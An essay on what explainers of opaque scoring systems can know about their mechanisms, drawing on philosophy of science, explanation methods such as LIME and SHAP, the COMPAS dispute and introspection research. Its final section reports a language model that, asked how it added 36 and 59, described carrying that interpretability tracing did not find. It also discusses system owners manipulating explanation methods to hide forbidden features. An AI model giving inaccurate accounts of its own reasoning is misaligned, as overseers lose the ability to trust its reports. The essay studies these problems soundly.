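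Many philosophers who study mechanisms would find this unsatisfying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a randomised trial, which can support the claim that a drug causes recovery without revealing how the drug works. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) discusses two cases where medicine has long relied on such knowledge, both from the philosopher Alex London. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. London concludes that people should judge algorithms, like drugs, by how well they work.

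Buijsman replies that a system that makes decisions is more like the doctor who prescribes a drug than the drug itself. A doctor who doesn't know how lithium works can still say why she prescribed it, for example because it had helped similar patients in trials. This is a fair objection to London, but it doesn't support premise 2. The doctor explains her decision by describing the evidence she relied on, and nobody thinks her explanation is defective because it leaves out her neurons. People want a true account of what the decision was based on, from her and perhaps also from a scoring system.

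Craver's discussion of Snell's law helps specify what the clerk knows and doesn't know. The law gives the angle at which light bends when it passes from water into glass. Craver accepts that it shows how the angle depends on the two materials and the direction of the incoming beam, and that a person can change the angle by changing these. But the law doesn't explain why light bends at all. The clerk likewise knows that the score depends on credit history, but not why it does. The applicant asked why she got her score, which is a different question from why scores depend on credit history. Premise 2 is false for her question, though it would be much more plausible if she had asked how the system works.

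Knowing the mechanism still matters, because it usually makes an explanation deeper. For Woodward, an explanation is deeper if it answers more questions about what would have happened under other conditions. Hooke's law gives the correct force for a stretched spring only up to a certain length, and a person who knows only the law may not know what that length is. The clerk is in the same position if he assumes that every extra year of credit history adds about 17 points. He can't tell from his two results whether every year adds the same amount, whether the gain stops after ten years, or whether it disappears for applicants with large debts.

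Craver illustrates the danger with Daniel Povinelli's experiments on chimpanzees. The animals used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of seven learned to avoid the trap, apparently by following the rule "insert the stick at the end furthest from the peanut". When Povinelli turned the tube over, which made the trap harmless, they kept following the rule. They had found a rule that worked but didn't understand why, so they couldn't tell when it no longer mattered.

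### Mechanisms that nobody had seen

If "access" means inspection, premise 3 conflicts with much of the history of science. In the 1850s and 1860s, Gregor Mendel crossed pea plants that had round seeds with plants that had wrinkled seeds, and all the resulting seeds were round. He then let these hybrids fertilise themselves and counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones in the next generation, a ratio of nearly three to one.

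The ratio makes sense if each pea has two hereditary factors for seed shape, receives one at random from each parent, and is wrinkled only if both factors are of the wrinkled kind. Mendel could check this hypothesis by growing plants from the round seeds. One in three of these seeds should have no wrinkled factor and grow into a plant that produces only round seeds. Of 565 plants he grew, 193 produced only round seeds and 372 produced both kinds, close to the predicted ratio of one to two. Historians disagree about how literally Mendel took the factors, but biologists after 1900 used them to explain inheritance for decades before anyone knew that they consisted of DNA.

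Mendel had no access to the mechanism of inheritance. He worked from controlled crosses, large counts and a hypothesis simple enough to predict exact numbers for experiments he hadn't yet done. His explanation also had limits, because nobody could have used pea counts to explain the exceptions to his law of segregation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions meiotic drive, for example, in which one version of a gene gets into more than half of the eggs or sperm.

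Scientists took longer to accept molecules. Nineteenth-century physicists explained the pressure of a gas by molecules hitting the walls of its container. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell derived the surprising result that the viscosity of a gas should not depend on its density, and his own experiments later confirmed this over a wide range. Even so, prominent scientists such as Ernst Mach and Wilhelm Ostwald regarded molecules as at best a useful fiction.

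From 1908 Jean Perrin studied tiny grains of resin suspended in water. He measured how their number fell with height and how far they wandered, and from each measurement he calculated Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. He then compared his results with estimates from other phenomena, including the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay. About a dozen methods gave values between roughly 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. Such different methods would be very unlikely to agree if molecules did not exist. Ostwald came to accept that they did, even though Perrin had never seen a molecule, only resin grains that were vastly larger.

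Such cases are normal in the study of mechanisms. Rabiza notes that scientists often infer that a component exists from what it does, and treat it as an essential part of the mechanism without having observed it directly. But Craver's main example shows how inference can also fall short.

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the action potential, the brief pulse of voltage by which a nerve cell sends a signal. Sodium and potassium ions cross the cell's membrane during the pulse. Their formula for the sodium current was

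$$I_{\text{Na}} = G_{\text{Na}}\, m^3 h\, (V - V_{\text{Na}}),$$

where $G_{\text{Na}}$ is the membrane's greatest possible conductance for sodium and $V - V_{\text{Na}}$ measures the electrical drive on the ions. The quantities $m$ and $h$ vary between 0 and 1 with voltage and time. It is tempting to read a mechanism into $m^3h$. Perhaps three particles must each move into position to let sodium through, each with probability $m$, and a fourth particle must not be blocking the way, with probability $h$.

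Hodgkin and Huxley had a mechanism in mind when they wrote their equations, which predicted the nerve impulse very well. But they wrote that this agreement was no evidence for the mechanism, because very different equations could probably have fitted the data equally well. They called their equations an "empirical description" of how the membrane's permeability changes. In the following decades, Bertil Hille, Clay Armstrong and others proposed that ions pass through protein channels with gates. At first the idea was so controversial that senior scientists at meetings asked speakers to declare that the word "channel" implied nothing about the mechanism.

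Craver lists the kinds of evidence that eventually settled the matter. Researchers isolated the channels, worked out the sequence of their components, recorded currents through single channels, and blocked them with drugs. He draws some tests from this history for telling real parts from useful fictions. A real part has a stable set of properties, and independent methods can detect it. People can use it to change other things in the mechanism. It exists in the relevant conditions, not only in contrived ones, and it makes a difference to the phenomenon. He adds that there is no clear threshold at which a posited part becomes a real one.

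A person who can only query a closed model is more like Mendel than Perrin. She can run thousands of controlled experiments in an afternoon. If the system is a short points formula, this may be enough. She would find that each extra month of history adds one point, that the gain stops at 100 months, and that debt has the same effect whatever the history. Like Mendel, she could then predict scores for files she hadn't tried.

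With a large neural network, her position is closer to that of Hodgkin and Huxley. Many different arrangements of weights can produce the same outputs on every file she has tried, so she can't infer from a good fit which arrangement the model uses. She can't block a unit, as physiologists blocked sodium channels. All her evidence comes through the same inputs and outputs, whereas Perrin could compare results from a dozen methods. She does know some things Mendel didn't, because people build these systems by published methods and she can study open models of the same type. This helps her judge which mechanisms are likely, although the closed model may differ from the open ones. The loan applicant, who can't experiment, has no comparable evidence of her own.

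### Possible mechanisms and incomplete ones

Craver's terms are useful for describing what explainers without access to the mechanism can offer. A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that would produce the phenomenon if they existed. A how-actually model describes the ones that actually produce it. How-plausibly models fall between the two and are more or less consistent with what people already know about the parts. Craver insists that a how-possibly model is not an adequate explanation, however well it reproduces the phenomenon. For example, a person can multiply numbers with two sliding sticks marked with logarithmic scales, but most people don't multiply that way.

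Models also differ in completeness. A mechanism sketch leaves gaps, and an ideally complete description would include everything relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon. How much detail is enough depends on the question, and Craver doubts that anyone should want the complete version, which would be too long for a human to use.

An explanation's completeness is separate from its truth. Suppose the clerk draws a detailed diagram in which the system computes a "stability rating" from credit history and multiplies it by a "capacity rating" from income. The diagram has no gaps, and it may even give the right scores, but he made up both ratings. An engineer might say only that a separate rule caps the score of anyone with less than two years of history, and that she doesn't know how the network computes the score before the cap. Her account leaves out most of the mechanism, but it describes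 a real part of it, and if the cap held the applicant's score at 541, her account is a much better explanation than the diagram.

Besides their equations, Hodgkin and Huxley had a sketch of the mechanism. They knew that changes in the membrane's permeability produce the action potential and that ions then flow across the membrane as an electric current. Craver counts this as a partial explanation because it explains the shape of the pulse by the currents but doesn't explain the changes in permeability. Later research showed that parts of their equations correspond to features of the channels, a match Craver calls fortuitous. So a guess about a mechanism can turn out to be partly right even if it was unwarranted at the time.

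Gaps in an explanation do the most harm when its wording hides them. Craver warns about "filler terms" such as "process", "encode" and "represent", which can name an activity without describing it. When the clerk says "The system weighs your credit history against your income", this means only that both facts affect the score in some way, though it sounds like a description of a mechanism. He may not have checked that they do affect it.

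An explainer without access can narrow down the possible mechanisms by testing unusual conditions. Craver points out that two mechanisms may behave identically in normal conditions but differently when something blocks or disturbs them. He also recommends looking at by-products. Sodium channels move a slight electric charge when they open. This movement seems to play no part in the nerve's signalling, but any correct account of the channel has to explain it. The clerk could test the scoring system by leaving a field blank or entering a credit history of 90 years. If the system returned the same score for 90 years as for nine, he could discard every model in which a longer history always improves the score. He would have fewer how-possibly models, though perhaps still a great many.

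### Explaining the world with an opaque model

Some philosophers think that the opacity of a model matters less than this implies. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main limit on scientists' understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon they want to understand. She begins with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of counters sit on a grid and any counter moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated. It makes no difference whether someone runs the model with coins or on a computer, or in which programming language. But until researchers found some evidence that such preferences about neighbours affect where real people live, the model showed only how segregation could arise.

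Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, called deep patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical conditions. Its link to disease is weaker. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, and its makers suspected this was because doctors test for the condition in routine check-ups. This suggests that the network partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests, not only disease.

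The last network guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it picked out the gay person from a pair with 91 per cent accuracy for men and 83 per cent for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and the shape of the face. Sullivan replies that many of the features it used were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, and that other evidence counts against the theory. In her view, some of the three networks help people understand more than others because their links to the world differ, not because one is more opaque than another.

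Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan overstates how much such models explain. Jensen regards a machine-learning model as a phenomenological model, one that the data support well but that doesn't explain the dependencies it captures. On this view, the obstacle to understanding is "mechanism uncertainty", ignorance of the causal mechanisms behind those dependencies. This would put deep patient in the same class as Hodgkin and Huxley's equations. However, Jensen means the mechanisms of the disease, so the reply doesn't settle how much scientists need to know about the inside of the network.

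There is a more direct reason to think that scientists need to know something about the mechanism. They can't check whether a network's basis for its predictions matches the causes in the world without some idea of what that basis is. Sullivan herself mentions a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Evidence about wolf anatomy would not have exposed the problem, because the problem was in what the network used. Her criticism of the orientation study also relies on knowing that the network used grooming. Opacity can therefore cause link uncertainty, and removing some of the opacity may be the only way to reduce that uncertainty.

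Sullivan accepts part of this. She says that indirect methods, such as maps of the image regions that most affected an output, can reveal enough about how a network works. She also grants that it is hard to see how people could use a system to explain much if they know only its inputs and outputs. In a later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), she argues that people need more transparency about a model's inferences where mistakes would do more harm.

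Sullivan's argument concerns what people can learn from a model about diseases or neighbourhoods. She says that opacity can prevent people from understanding how the model itself works, so her argument does not justify the lender in leaving the applicant uninformed.

### The condition that survives

The strong explainer condition is false. Mendel explained inheritance without inspecting the mechanism, and a clerk who changes one entry in a file can explain part of a score. The weak condition requires some warranted knowledge of the mechanism. The clerk knows that something in the system makes the score depend on credit history, but he can't name any part of the mechanism. The weak condition is therefore false too, unless what he knows counts as knowledge of the mechanism, in which case the condition requires very little.

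A better condition ties what explainers may claim to the evidence they have:

An explainer can explain why a system produced an output only to the extent that she has good evidence about what the output depended on. If her explanation describes the system's internal parts, she needs good evidence about those parts, but she does not need to have inspected them.

The evidence may come from inspection, experiment or a trustworthy witness, such as an engineer who has traced the score. Without such a witness, the clerk can tell the applicant that the same file with four more years of history would have scored 610, but not that the network has a unit for financial stability, even if it has one.

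## What inputs and outputs alone can show

When the clerk added four years to the applicant's credit history and saw the output rise from 541 to 610, he was experimenting on a system he couldn't inspect. Researchers have turned such experiments into standard methods. The best known are LIME, counterfactual explanations and SHAP. All three are post-hoc, meaning they explain an output after the model has produced it. In their general forms they need only black-box access, although SHAP also needs a set of example files for comparison. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that such methods work on models of any complexity and don't require the owner to disclose the model to anyone.

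### Three ways to use queries

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It imitates the model near one applicant with a formula simple enough to read. The user makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, sends each copy to the model and records the score. She then fits a weighted sum to those scores:

$$g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_n z_n, \quad \text{chosen to minimise} \quad \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_x}\big[(g(z) - f(z))^2\big].$$

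Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the applicant's file, $\pi_x$ is the rule for making altered copies, and the second expression is the average squared difference between the formula and the model. The weights are the explanation. A positive weight on credit history means that longer histories went with higher scores among the copies.

LIME gives the slope of the best straight line through one neighbourhood. The simple points formula from earlier adds one point for each month of credit history, up to 100 months. Consider a man with 90 months. If the copies of his file are spread evenly from 80 to 100 months, LIME gives a full point per month. If they are spread from 60 to 120, it gives about 0.74, although each month adds either one point or none. Both answers are correct for their neighbourhoods, so the man needs to know which neighbourhood the lender used. *Explaining Explanations to Society*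 (Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, 2019) adds that a linear model fitted to a system's inputs and outputs may be pleasant to read without being a true and complete account of what happens inside the system.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 to help people understand, contest and change automated decisions. A counterfactual is the file most like the applicant's that would have received a different decision:

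$$x_c = \arg\min_{z}\; d(x, z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(z) \neq D(x),$$

where $D$ is the decision and $d$ measures the distance between two files. In practice, a program can search for a file that makes $\lambda\,(f(z) - t)^2 + d(x, z)$ small, where $t$ is the score the applicant needs, and raise $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $t$. Many programs settle for a close file, without proving that it is the closest.

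Under the points formula, the applicant has 541 points and needs 600. She would reach 600 with 59 more months of history, or with $59,000 more income, or by paying off her $10,000 debt and waiting 39 months. Which of these is "closest" depends on how many dollars the designer of $d$ counts as equal to a month. Each of these counterfactuals is true, and she could check it by submitting the altered file. None of them singles out a cause of the refusal, and with real models there are many more. In a standard set of German credit records with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every individual.

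SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides the gap between the applicant's score and the average score among her features. It relies on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Imagine that someone learns the facts in the applicant's file one at a time, in random order, and revises the expected score after each. The Shapley value of a feature is the average revision it causes, over all possible orders:

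$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is the set known before feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected score given the features in $S$. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The values always add up to the applicant's score minus the average score. But the formula doesn't specify how to calculate $v(S)$, and different methods can give different explanations of the same score.

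### Two models that the records can't separate

Suppose a lender's model takes two yes/no features: whether the applicant has at least five years of credit history, and whether she has lived in the country for at least five years. In the lender's records the two answers always match, and half of all applicants have two yeses. Model A outputs 1 if the first answer is yes and 0 otherwise. Model B does the same with the second answer. An applicant with two yeses gets 1 from both models, and the average output is 0.5, so there is 0.5 to divide between her two features.

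The conditional version of SHAP defines $v(S)$ as the average output among people in the records who share the applicant's known features. The interventional version fixes those features at her values and fills in the others from people drawn at random, whether or not the combination ever occurs. The table gives the four values of $v$ for each model.

| Features known | Conditional, model A | Conditional, model B | Interventional, model A | Interventional, model B |
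|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With two features there are only two orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two differences. For the first feature of model A, the conditional version gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.25,$$

and the interventional version gives

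$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.5)\big] = 0.5.$$

The same arithmetic gives the other entries. The conditional version assigns 0.25 to each feature in both models. The interventional version assigns the two features 0.5 and 0 in model A, and 0 and 0.5 in model B.

The conditional values correctly measure how much each fact tells you about the score, which is the same for both facts among the lender's real applicants. They don't show which fact the model used. No study of past decisions could, because the records contain only people with two yeses, who get 1 from both models, and people with two noes, who get 0 from both. To tell the models apart, you have to submit a file that doesn't occur in the records, such as that of a recent arrival with a long credit history. Model A returns 1 for this file and model B returns 0. The interventional values can show which fact the model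 used because calculating them involves submitting such files.

The difference would matter a great deal to a recent immigrant if the lender had begun to accept their credit history from abroad. But unusual files can distract from ordinary decisions. Bordt and colleagues note that many models can fit the same data about equally well yet differ where there is little or no data, so an explanation that depends on those regions may be somewhat arbitrary. An explainer who uses SHAP should therefore say which version produced the numbers and which people served as the comparison.

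### What 900 queries leave open

Suppose another system takes ten yes/no facts about an applicant and answers "approve" or "refuse". There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible files. A tester who has submitted 900 different files doesn't know the answers to the other 124. Each of those could be approved or refused, so $2^{124}$ decision rules, about $2 \times 10^{37}$, agree with everything she has seen. In this small case she could submit the remaining 124 files and learn every answer. But each additional yes/no fact doubles the number of files, and with 30 facts there are more than a billion.

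Assumptions can greatly reduce the work. If the tester can read the score and knows that the system adds a fixed number of points for each yes, eleven queries are enough. She submits one file with ten noes, then ten files with a single yes each, every time to a different question. However, what she says about the other 1,013 files then depends almost entirely on the assumption. If the system also deducted 50 points for answering yes to both the third and the seventh question, her eleven queries would miss it.

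Defenders of query-based methods can reply that the applicant wants to know about her own file, not the whole rule. If changing one entry changes her score, that entry is a cause of the score in Woodward's sense, however the rule treats untested files.

Well-chosen queries can also reveal when a model's accurate predictions rest on a bad basis. Gilpin and colleagues mention a classifier for breast cancer scans that was very accurate because it had learned the resolution of the scanner's camera. Submitting the same scan at two resolutions would test for this directly.

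Random queries support claims about how often something happens. Suppose a tester draws 300 applicants' files at random, changes only the postcode in each, and never sees the decision change. She can then be 95 per cent confident that the change would alter fewer than one decision in 100 among applicants like these, but she can't say that it would never alter one. The counting argument undermines claims of "never", but it is a weak objection to a claim that the system did something in a particular case.

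Queries cannot show how the system computes its answers. One program might approve applicants by adding up points for the ten facts, while another looks up the answer in a stored list of 1,024 lines. They could agree on every possible file, so no query would tell them apart. But to make credit history count for less, an engineer could change one number in the first program and might have to change hundreds of lines in the second.

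Which mechanism a network uses can matter to applicants too. One network might estimate a person's ethnic group from her name and postcode and then lower her score because of it. Another might lower the score directly for the same names and postcodes, without estimating ethnicity. If the two networks' scores matched for every applicant, a tester with unlimited queries could establish that names and postcodes affect scores, and by how much, but she could not tell from the scores which network she was testing.

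### Explanations from a party with opposed interests

So far the person running the queries has wanted to find out the truth. Bordt and colleagues distinguish such cooperative contexts, such as debugging and scientific research, from adversarial ones, in which the explainer and the explainee want different things. A bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use its explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has a reason to prefer explanations she can't use. She may also deal with the bank only once, so it has less to fear from losing her trust than an adviser who sees her every year would.

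The bank wouldn't have to say anything false, because reputable methods for explaining predictions disagree. Bordt and colleagues applied four such methods to one person's prediction from a model trained on income data. A version of SHAP gave a large share of the credit to the first of 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth highest. In another test, two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions for a diabetes dataset, but SHAP explained even the matching predictions differently. In a simple constructed example, changing only the group of people used for comparison moved almost all the credit from one feature to another. A system's owner can also deliberately make such methods produce misleading explanations.

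Bordt and colleagues conclude from this ambiguity that a complicated model generally has no "true internal reason" for a decision. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that there is no uniquely correct way to divide credit for a score among a dozen interacting features. This doesn't mean there is no fact about what the score depended on. Whether this applicant would have got the loan with a different postcode and an otherwise identical file has one answer, and every correct method must be consistent with it. The danger is that a bank will present the answer to one narrow question as "the reason".

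Their practical advice is sounder. An outside examiner must be able to query the system even to check that the bank's explanations are related to its decisions. Once she can query it, she would do better to ignore the explanations and test the system herself, for example by measuring how it treats different groups in a set of files she has chosen. Some of her tests may resemble LIME or SHAP, but she will make the choices in them.

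Most applicants can't do this. They receive one decision and one explanation through a website. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) ask what such an applicant can verify. They compare her to someone whom a nightclub bouncer turns away "because of your white shoes". She can check that she is wearing white shoes and that being turned away fits the stated reason, but not that the bouncer turns away everyone in white shoes. They prove that a single explanation can pass both of her checks even if the real decision used a feature that the provider wants to hide, such as her age.

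With more queries, she can look for what they call an incoherent pair: two people who match on every permitted feature but get different decisions. If the club admits someone else in white shoes who differs from her only in skin colour, then white shoes don't fully explain why she was turned away. One such pair proves that a forbidden feature made a difference. Any system that uses forbidden features has at least one such pair, but in the worst case finding it may require searching every possible input.

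Le Merrer and Trédan measured how hard the search might be with 30 small neural networks trained on German credit records. They treated employment, age, foreign status, and sex and marital status as forbidden features, and replaced these features in real profiles with values from other real profiles. Replacing all four at once changed 4.25 per cent of decisions, and replacing only sex and marital status changed 0.27 per cent. They estimated that a user would have to test 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99 per cent confident that there was no discrimination. A simple calculation from their percentages gives lower numbers, about 107 and 1,700, which would still be far too many for one applicant to test.

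These figures are partly reassuring, because a forbidden feature that takes thousands of queries to catch rarely changes a decision. But pairs that differ only in sex or age can't reveal a system that uses other entries, such as occupation, as a stand-in for them. A tester would have to vary those entries too, and then decide which of the resulting differences were legitimate.

### Whether the decision was wrong

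An applicant who is refused a loan may want to show that the lender made a mistake. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) calls the ability to contest algorithmic decisions central to people's agency, and many writers have expected explanation methods to provide it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that popular methods help much less with this than expected. They count a refusal as wrong in the strongest sense if the applicant would have repaid, and in a weaker sense if people with her features repay often enough to meet the lender's own threshold.

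An applicant might use a counterfactual to argue that someone almost identical to her would have got the loan, so she should have got it too. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if the two deserve the same decision, this shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere nearby, not necessarily in her case.

They construct a model to show this. Applicants have a single feature $x$ between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repaying, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.5. The model is badly wrong because it estimates this probability as $2x$ for applicants below 0.5 and $2 - 2x$ for the rest. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while one at 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. The first applicant can truthfully say that she was refused because of a tiny difference in $x$, but the lender's mistake was to approve the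 second, who has only a 26 per cent chance of repaying.

LIME does no better in this example. Around $x = 0.60$, the model's estimate falls as $x$ rises, although the true probability of repayment increases. LIME would show this downward slope, and an applicant who expected a higher value to help her would rightly find it suspicious. Yet the model correctly approves everyone near 0.60. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a similar result for Anchors, which looks for a few facts in a file that are enough to keep the decision the same when the other facts change. Their theorems don't cover SHAP.

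These failures would remain even for someone who had every weight of the model rather than black-box access. She would know exactly how the model computes 0.40 for the applicant at 0.20, but would still need to find out how often such people repay.

Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend other evidence, such as an error in the file. In the earlier example, the credit bureau sent the wrong account date. If the applicant can prove the true date and show that the model approves her with it, the lender can uphold the refusal only by doubting its own model. To test the true date, she needs limited permission to try other inputs, which Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access. A single query gives her a strong case because she has independent evidence of which input was right.

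Another kind of evidence comes from training many equally well-supported models. Suppose the lender repeats its training procedure 100 times with different arbitrary choices, and 30 of the resulting models would approve the applicant while 70 would refuse her. Whichever decision is right given her features, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. The applicant can't discover this by querying the one model the lender uses. She may also have evidence that the model never considered, such as a signed offer of a better job, and Freiesleben and colleagues think lenders should have to consider it.

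### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known attempt to work out a secret score from the outside used no queries. COMPAS is a tool for estimating the risk that a defendant will commit another crime, and the company Northpointe sold it without publishing the full formula. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined whether it was biased against black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014, then matched the scores with criminal records.

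Some of their findings concerned only the outputs. COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants who did not reoffend within two years as medium or high risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe answered that the scores were fair by another standard, because people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Vadlamani and colleagues cite an auditing tool that confirmed both sides' claims. Anyone with the scores and the arrest records can check these figures, so this part of the dispute is about which standard of fairness to use, and people can argue about that without knowing the formula.

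ProPublica also made a claim about what the scores depended on. It fitted a statistical model to the scores of 6,172 defendants and reported that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white ones to get a higher score, after adjusting for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and sex. For the separate score that predicts violent crime, the figure was 77 per cent. ProPublica wrote that its statistical test had "isolated the effect of race". A tester with query access could have changed one questionnaire answer and left the others alone. ProPublica had to compare different people, so its result depended on the model correctly describing how their other differences affected the scores.

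Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that ProPublica's analysis described the effect of age on COMPAS scores incorrectly. They began with Northpointe's documentation, which gives the score as a weighted sum of a person's age, age at first arrest, and several questionnaire-based subscales. Only the two ages can lower the score. So, among people of any given age, the lowest score should belong to someone just arrested for the first time, with the lowest possible result on every subscale. If the data include such a person at most ages, the lower edge of a plot of scores against age shows what age alone contributes.

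According to the documentation, that edge should be straight, but it is bent. In an earlier 2018 version of the paper, Rudin and colleagues estimated that each extra year of age lowers the raw score for general reoffending by about 0.056 up to the age of 33, 0.032 from then until 50, and 0.021 after that. ProPublica had sorted defendants into three age bands, so its model treated people of 26 and 44 alike. Black defendants in the Broward data tended to be younger than white ones, so a statistical model that gets the effect of age wrong may attribute some of it to race.

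After subtracting their age curve, Rudin and colleagues tried to predict the rest of the score with and without race. Including race improved the predictions only slightly. With one method, the typical error fell from 0.520 to 0.506. They therefore suggested that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. They also argued that an accurate imitation of COMPAS that uses race doesn't show that COMPAS uses race, because an imitation without race may be almost as accurate. The counting argument supports this point.

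The same caution applies to Rudin and colleagues' own reconstruction, which assumes that COMPAS adds up separate contributions from each input and that the data contain enough people with the lowest results on every subscale. They had none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse, so they could not check the second assumption for those subscales. They write that their hypotheses "cannot be verified" because only the designers of COMPAS have the true formula. Their work gives good reason to doubt that ProPublica had isolated the effect of race, but it is much weaker evidence that race, or something closely connected with it, has little influence on the score.

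Two defenders of COMPAS, Jackson and Mendoza, replied in 2020 that the published equation was only an informal description. In a rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin and colleagues asked whether the real equation first applies a secret transformation to the two ages. If it does, the bent line doesn't contradict the company's formula, but the company had not published its actual formula. A researcher allowed to submit a few dozen questionnaires that differed only in age could have determined the shape of the curve. More queries could have tested the questions about work and education. The dispute stayed open because outsiders lacked even black-box access, so it is poor evidence that such access is useless.

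Secrecy did more immediate harm to Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner whom a parole board turned down after an error on his COMPAS form. Rudin and colleagues recount that he noticed the wrong answer only afterwards, and that knowing about it did not help him because he couldn't show that it had affected his score. To find out whether it had, someone would have had to run COMPAS again with the correct answer.

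## Explanations that a model gives of itself

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring network with a language model. The model reads the applicant's file, writes a page of working and ends with a score of 541. The clerk can ask it why and get a fluent answer within seconds. The explainer and the mechanism are now the same system. That doesn't guarantee that the strong explainer condition holds, because a system can contain a mechanism and still give false accounts of it, as psychologists first found in people.

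### People who explain themselves

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a consumer survey they staged for passers-by. They asked 52 people which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone said no.

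They also discuss an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and Maier asked people to tie the ends together. After they had been stuck for several minutes, he casually set one cord swinging, and they typically tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum within 45 seconds. When asked where the idea came from, people said things like "It just dawned on me", and a psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, just under a third mentioned the swinging cord. But Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited it and denied that the swinging cord had helped. So even the people who mentioned the swinging cord may only have picked a plausible cause.

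Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often explain their behaviour from general theories about what causes what, not from a memory of the process. These explanations are right when the real cause happens to be plausible. If so, people who seem to be inspecting their own minds are really making an inference that an onlooker could also make. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present, and persistently denied that the others had influenced them. People who only heard a description of the experiments also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference.

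An inference can still be a good one. A loan officer who says that a short credit history put her off may well be right, because short histories do put loan officers off. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts this bleak view with that of Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who argued in 1984 that verbal reports are a rich source of data that researchers can combine with other data. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose many of their test situations because they expected people to be wrong about them. Their experiments show that a person can give a confident, fluent account of a cause without having access to it, but they don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life.

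### How a model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. Researchers traced which internal components influenced which others as the model worked out 36 + 59. They found two paths running in parallel:

1. On one path, components that respond to "something near 36" plus "something near 60" activated a component for sums near 92.
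2. On the other path, components for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated something like an entry in a memorised addition table, which indicates that the sum ends in 5.
3. The two results combined. A number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. The model's reply was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it does give 95, but the researchers found no carrying in the computation they had traced. The reply is partly right, since the model did use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but it is wrong about where the 9 in 95 came from.

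Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such examples. Training can therefore make a model good at adding and good at explaining addition without connecting the two skills. If that is right, the model would have described carrying no matter how it had actually added.

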